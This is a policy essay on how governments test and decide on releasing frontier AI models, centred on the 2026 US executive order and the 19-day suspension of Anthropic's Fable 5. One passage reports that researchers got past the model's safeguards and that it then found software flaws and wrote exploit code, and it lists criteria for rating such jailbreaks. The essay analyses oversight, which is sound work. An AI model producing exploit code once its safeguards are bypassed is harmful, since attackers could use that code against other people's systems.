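A tester who can examine a system only at the developer's invitation has a reason not to offend that developer. AISI has still published unwelcome findings, including that it could get past the safeguards of every system it tested. But its December 2025 report did not name the two systems whose safeguards it compared. AISI may have withheld the names for security reasons or to keep its access, and outsiders cannot tell which.

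Legal power removes this worry but creates others. A developer can hand over only what the law specifies, which may include an interface and thousands of pages of documents but not access to the engineer who knows where the model tends to fail. A regulator also needs staff who can use what it receives. AISI's technical staff have learned a lot without legal power, whereas the AI Office may soon have legal power but too few staff to achieve much with it.

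A combination of legal requirements and voluntary agreements would probably work better than either alone. The law would set the minimum access that every developer has to give testers, including a fixed number of days for testing before release, and developers could agree to offer more. The fixed period is as important as the access, but applying it to every product would delay many harmless ones, so it should apply only to models that are clearly more capable than those already available.

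Funding also affects a tester's independence. Taxpayers fund AISI, so it doesn't need developers as customers, whereas private testers do. A developer may not rehire a firm that keeps finding serious problems. It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to choose the tester.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

Governments have good reasons to keep some results secret. Publication can help attackers, and companies will share less if their rivals can read the results. But secrecy also protects a regulator that has missed something or backed down. For example, outsiders cannot currently tell whether a compliance dialogue in Brussels led to real change.

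Much of this secrecy is unnecessary. Governments could safely publish the same basic facts about a test that developers can, and say whether the developer resolved the testers' concerns before release. Where results must stay secret, a small committee of legislators could read them in full, as a British parliamentary committee already does for the intelligence agencies. The legislators could not reveal the details, but they could tell the public if a minister had ignored a warning.

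### One central body or many regulators

A central body can afford specialists and computing power that a transport or medicines regulator could never justify, and it can test a model once for everyone. But it knows much less than sector regulators do about hospitals, banks or schools, where the same model may be safe for one task and dangerous for another.

The EU has centralised part of its AI oversight. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Omnibus puts the AI Office in sole charge of many AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Other authorities keep their role in the excepted areas, which include regulated products, law enforcement, border management, the courts and many uses in finance. This division is reasonable in principle, but many of those authorities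 are not ready. 高 reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national office would be their contact point.

The UK leaves most uses of AI to existing regulators, while AISI concentrates on the most capable models. This split is likely to cause problems. Suppose AISI finds that a model gives worse medical advice when a user sounds upset. The medicines regulator would need to know, so that it could work out which approved products use the model and decide whether to warn hospitals. But if AISI learned this under a confidentiality agreement with the developer, it may not be free to tell the regulator. Such agreements should therefore allow AISI from the start to share safety findings with regulators.

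## From findings to a decision on release

Developers and officials usually have to decide on a release before the evidence is complete. A trial with novices may take a year when the launch is a month away. Developers and officials still have several options between releasing a model to everyone and banning it.

| Way to act | Evidence that triggers it | Cost if it is wrong | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
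| Threshold | A measurement, such as computing power or a test score | Harmless models wait if it is too low; dangerous ones pass if it is too high | Change the number |
| If-then commitment | A finding that a condition set in advance now holds | A needless delay, or a false sense of security | The developer rewrites it |
| Staged release | Results from the first group of users | People outside that group go without, including defenders | Return to an earlier stage, unless the weights are public |
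| Sandbox | A plan for a supervised trial, then its results | Harm to the people in the trial | End the trial |
| Temporary restriction | A specific report of serious danger | Customers lose a product they rely on | Lift it or let it lapse |
| Review or expiry date | A date or an event named in advance | A useful rule lapses, or officials renew a bad one out of habit | Pass the rule again, or repeal it |

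### Thresholds

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes using a threshold for training compute only to identify models that need a closer look, because the computing power used in training is a poor guide to harm. A company can also get around such a threshold by improving a finished model with further training that uses little additional computing power.

A threshold based on capability tracks the actual danger more closely but is harder to measure. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 8 out of 20. The score is 40%, but with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. If the developer ran 200 tasks, a score of 40% would narrow that range to between 33% and 47%. If it has no time to run that many, it should add the safeguards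 anyway or set the trigger well below the level it fears.

### Commitments that companies can rewrite

In an if-then commitment, a developer decides how it will respond to a test result before anyone knows the result. For example, it might promise that if its model can give novices real help with a biological weapon, it will not release the model until outside testers have tried for 200 hours to get past its safeguards and failed. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do about it. The company's safety staff also don't have to win an argument about the response in the week of a launch. Anthropic added extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a commitment of this kind.

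The developer usually decides whether the condition holds, and it can also change the promise. Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safety measures. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The main argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the less careful ones set the pace. That problem is real, but it already existed in 2023, and a promise to pause is only needed when rivals are still developing AI. Two months after the change, Anthropic did hold back Claude Mythos Preview, but at its own discretion. In November 2026 The Next Web reported that the organisers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had cited the change.

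California's SB 53 makes such changes harder to hide. Large frontier developers must publish their frameworks, follow them, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. But a company can still weaken a commitment. A stricter rule would apply the weakened commitment only to models whose training had not yet begun, so that no company could rewrite a commitment after seeing the test result that triggered it.

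### Staged release and sandboxes

In a staged release, the experience of early users helps determine who gets the model next. For example, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic followed its restricted release of Mythos with a general release of Fable, which has the same underlying capabilities but stronger filters.

The reason for a stage should determine when it ends. If the aim is to give defenders time, the developer should look at how many serious flaws the defenders have repaired. If the worry is jailbreaks, it should look at how long skilled testers need to find one. Without a condition set in advance, a stage may end because a rival has launched a better model. Staging can also harm those outside the first group, such as a rural hospital that faces attackers who have found a comparable model elsewhere.

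A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a real product, often under relaxed rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a company and a regulator agree on a plan for the trial. The regulator will not fine the company for breaking the Act as long as the company follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith. The company must still compensate anyone it harms, and the regulator can suspend the trial.

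Utah has tried something similar in medicine. In January 2026 it let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew routine prescriptions, with doctors checking the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If the system made a mistake in one renewal out of 100, those checks would have a 92% chance of catching at least one mistake. They would almost certainly miss a mistake that happens once in 10,000 renewals. Sandboxes therefore suit products whose failures are fairly common and do limited harm, but they are much less useful for the rare catastrophes that people fear from frontier models.

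### Temporary restrictions and expiry dates

A temporary restriction gives officials time to check an alarming report. Suppose a newly discovered jailbreak might let criminals do $10 billion of damage, and taking the model offline costs its users $200 million a week. If a week's pause would prevent all the damage, it is worthwhile if the report has more than a 2% chance of being right. But if criminals could switch to other models, the pause might prevent only a tenth of the damage, and the chance would have to exceed 20%. Officials may reasonably pause the model before they know which case applies, but they need to find out quickly because each further week must be justified separately.

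An expiry date forces officials to decide whether to keep a restriction, since it ends unless somebody renews it. A review date is weaker because officials can hold the review and change nothing. But expiry dates can also remove rules that nearly everyone wants. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 during a government shutdown. Expiry therefore works better for a restriction on one model, where a lapse makes the product available again, than for a law that supplies officials with information.

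### The United States: from a 90-day draft to Executive Order 14409

Over about ten weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government used a threshold, staged release and a temporary restriction, almost entirely without new legislation. Until then, federal testing had relied on agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests models that companies choose to share.

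Under the early agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out other frontier developers, though more have since signed. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, thought this arrangement was enough, since companies could share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release and the government could respond through existing channels.

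In May the White House prepared an executive order that would have gone further. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft that would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. The White House invited company leaders to a signing on 21 May but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already in the air. President Trump said the order might hinder America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly called that morning to warn that voluntary review could turn into licensing.

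The length of the review was a difficulty. KRDO reported that some companies preferred about 14 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but doubted that CAISI had the resources to review every model in a 90-day queue, since developers had recently released six models within three months. On 2 June Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit. It made few other substantive changes, according to the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

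The text of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a sequence of steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one that reaches the threshold. The NSA director decides after consulting other officials.
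3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period in the third step ends when the trusted partners get the model, although many accounts say it ends at public release. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so it could stay within that group indefinitely without breaking the 30-day limit.

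The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Its threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but dangerous in biology would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it by agreement. The NSA is a sensible judge of hacking tools, but the order gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role.

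### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group of partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only orally.

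Researchers at Amazon raised the concern after finding a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Existing AI was the right baseline here because the question was whether withdrawing Fable 5 would keep this ability from attackers, though it can be a misleading baseline in other cases.

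Anthropic also proposed four criteria for rating a jailbreak:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first rating, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. These ratings would be more convincing if they came from someone other than the company selling the model, but a government can at least use them to decide what to ask before it acts.

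Officials gave more than one reason for the order. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one told Axios that the administration had earlier tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Needing time for that work is a coherent reason for a short delay, but a new filter on Fable 5 would not make the government more secure.

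On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also rejected harmless programming requests more often. CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that good, it is hard to see why the government needed to keep the model offline for so long.

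The remedy did not match the order either, since the order was meant to block foreign access and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the Commerce Department's concerns, especially about foreign access.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The department used a type of confidential letter that tells one company it needs a licence to export something. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question never sees its weights or code, and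 regulators had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government could answer that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on its replies. That risk is real but has little to do with Amazon's jailbreak. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, which ended a week later.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" because the company had planned an open one. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites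 an Axios report that the administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

The administration met the order's 1 August deadline for finishing the voluntary framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but still not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

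*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models. There is a case for the exemption, because open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones and a review could burden small developers. But if an open model reached the hacking threshold, it could be released without that review, and a mistaken release would be permanent. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, so they also had little say.

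The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides then agreed on a narrower request in September, but the government refused that too on 30 October.

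The refusal came with an index of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) counts 60 pages:

- **The framework:** seven pages, dated 31 July.
- **Legal authority:** a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May.
- **Trusted partners:** 28 messages to AI developers, with 46 pages in all, naming partners cleared for early access.

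The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets, although Constantin had described it as unclassified in August. The messages about partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The government says it withheld the partners' names because they come from companies' confidential customer lists. That may justify withholding the names, but not the criteria for choosing them. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

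### Judging the American case

| | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Framework under the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A report of a jailbreak | A preview of the model for officials | A classified hacking threshold |
| Evidence given to the developer | An oral account, by Anthropic's description | Not public | Test results "as appropriate" |
| Decision-maker | Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the government's request | NSA director designates the model; developer and government choose partners |
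| Right of challenge | A lawsuit | No formal order to appeal | None in the order |
| End date | None stated | None stated | 30 days for government access, none for partners' access |

**Trigger.** Acting on Amazon's report was defensible because an unknown jailbreak in a very capable model deserves a prompt check. Anthropic says the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and that it had warned at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable. Early access did not prevent the crisis because the two sides had not agreed which kind of jailbreak would justify a recall. The framework's threshold may have settled the separate question of which models to review, but it is not public.

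Nearly everything the public knows about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic. The government may have had secret information that would justify what it did. On the published evidence, a pause of a few days to compare Fable 5 with other models was reasonable, but a pause of 19 days was not.

The decision-maker changed from case to case. The Commerce Department issued the June order, the White House cyber office sent the October refusal, and the NSA director designates models under Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director controls both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, so no outsider with the right expertise is in a position to catch an error.

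The right to challenge a restriction matters most when the restriction is short, because an ordinary lawsuit would outlast it. Anthropic had to obey at once and negotiate. It might have won in court months later, but by then its customers could have moved to a rival.

The lack of an end date gave the government leverage in that negotiation. By the end, Anthropic had promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside their testers, and computing power for government research. These may be good things for a developer to provide, and the company presents them partly as a continuation of existing work. But it announced them on the day the government lifted the controls, so outsiders cannot tell how freely it agreed.

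### The administration's reasons

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* presents the order as a way to get "the best and safest tech" into use quickly, in partnership with industry. Speed is a serious argument for the order, because agencies had 60 days to produce a framework while Congress could have taken years, and Mythos was already evidence of what the next models might do. A voluntary scheme is also easier to correct than a statute.

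The security argument supports keeping some of the process secret, but not all of it. Attackers would learn from a published hacking benchmark which skills the government fears most, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. De Mooy notes that the US government has long published simple limits in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

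Officials needed no new law to invite companies to share their models, because companies are free to refuse. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made the process compulsory without relying on an existing statute or getting Congress to pass a new one. The invitation also lets officials build a benchmark now that a future law could use. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers this the order's main achievement.

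### Whether this is licensing

The text of Executive Order 14409 does not require government approval before a release, so critics point to what officials have done. The day after the government cut off Fable 5, Transformer accused it of creating a licensing regime, and the worst version of one, because there were no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The Center for American Progress makes a fuller argument that a request is no longer voluntary once the government has punished a company that refused one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick helped the critics' case by writing that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

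The charge is largely right for June and July. Anthropic declined to hold back a model and lost it for 19 days, and OpenAI then waited for permission. Later events are harder to judge because the government will not release the records that contain the evidence. In September, the administration asked companies to keep new models from British testers, which suggests that its influence had lasted. Still, two cases do not show what would happen to a smaller developer that went ahead anyway, and the export controls might not survive a court challenge.

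If it is a licensing system, it lacks the protections that normally come with one. An applicant for a drug licence knows what evidence to submit and can appeal a refusal, whereas a developer of a frontier model may not know the threshold for approval or the reasons for a decision. Officials could also favour one company over another undetected. The uncertainty is a problem for developers too. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry were yearning for a return to the Biden administration's style of regulation, which Trump had promised to end.

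### Proposals for a better process

The proposed reforms mostly accept that the government should sometimes be able to stop a release. Anthropic itself wants the government to have that power, under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

**Published criteria.** De Mooy wants the government to state which categories of capability lead to review, so that developers can predict whether their models will be reviewed. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do. A company that runs a water system, for example, could then apply on the basis of its role rather than its contacts in Washington.

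**Independent assessors.** The Federation of American Scientists also proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and specialists, and they do not depend on developers for money. They would be much less independent of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them. Adding a civilian assessor such as CAISI would help, provided it could publish its conclusions. De Mooy cites a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on models.

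De Mooy proposes that a developer can release a model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This would stop officials from delaying a release by doing nothing. But a developer could also use up the review period by giving testers poor access, so the period should start only when testers have everything they need.

The Center for American Progress would let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Judges can read secret evidence in private, so secrecy alone is no reason to exclude them.

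The June dispute could have gone differently under rules like these. The timetable below is an illustration, and no current bill sets these periods.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Commerce Department suspends Fable 5 for 72 hours and sends Anthropic the jailbreak in writing |
| 1 to 3 | CAISI and an independent laboratory test whether the method gives attackers anything that other available models do not |
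| 4 | If it does not, the suspension lapses. If it does, the department can extend it for 14 days, with written reasons that a judge can review |
| 18 | The restriction ends unless a court approves a longer one |
| 30 | The department publishes the length of the suspension, the reason and the outcome |

Fable 5 would have been back online on the fourth day if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is correct. Otherwise, the government would have had a lawful way to keep the model offline, and Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.
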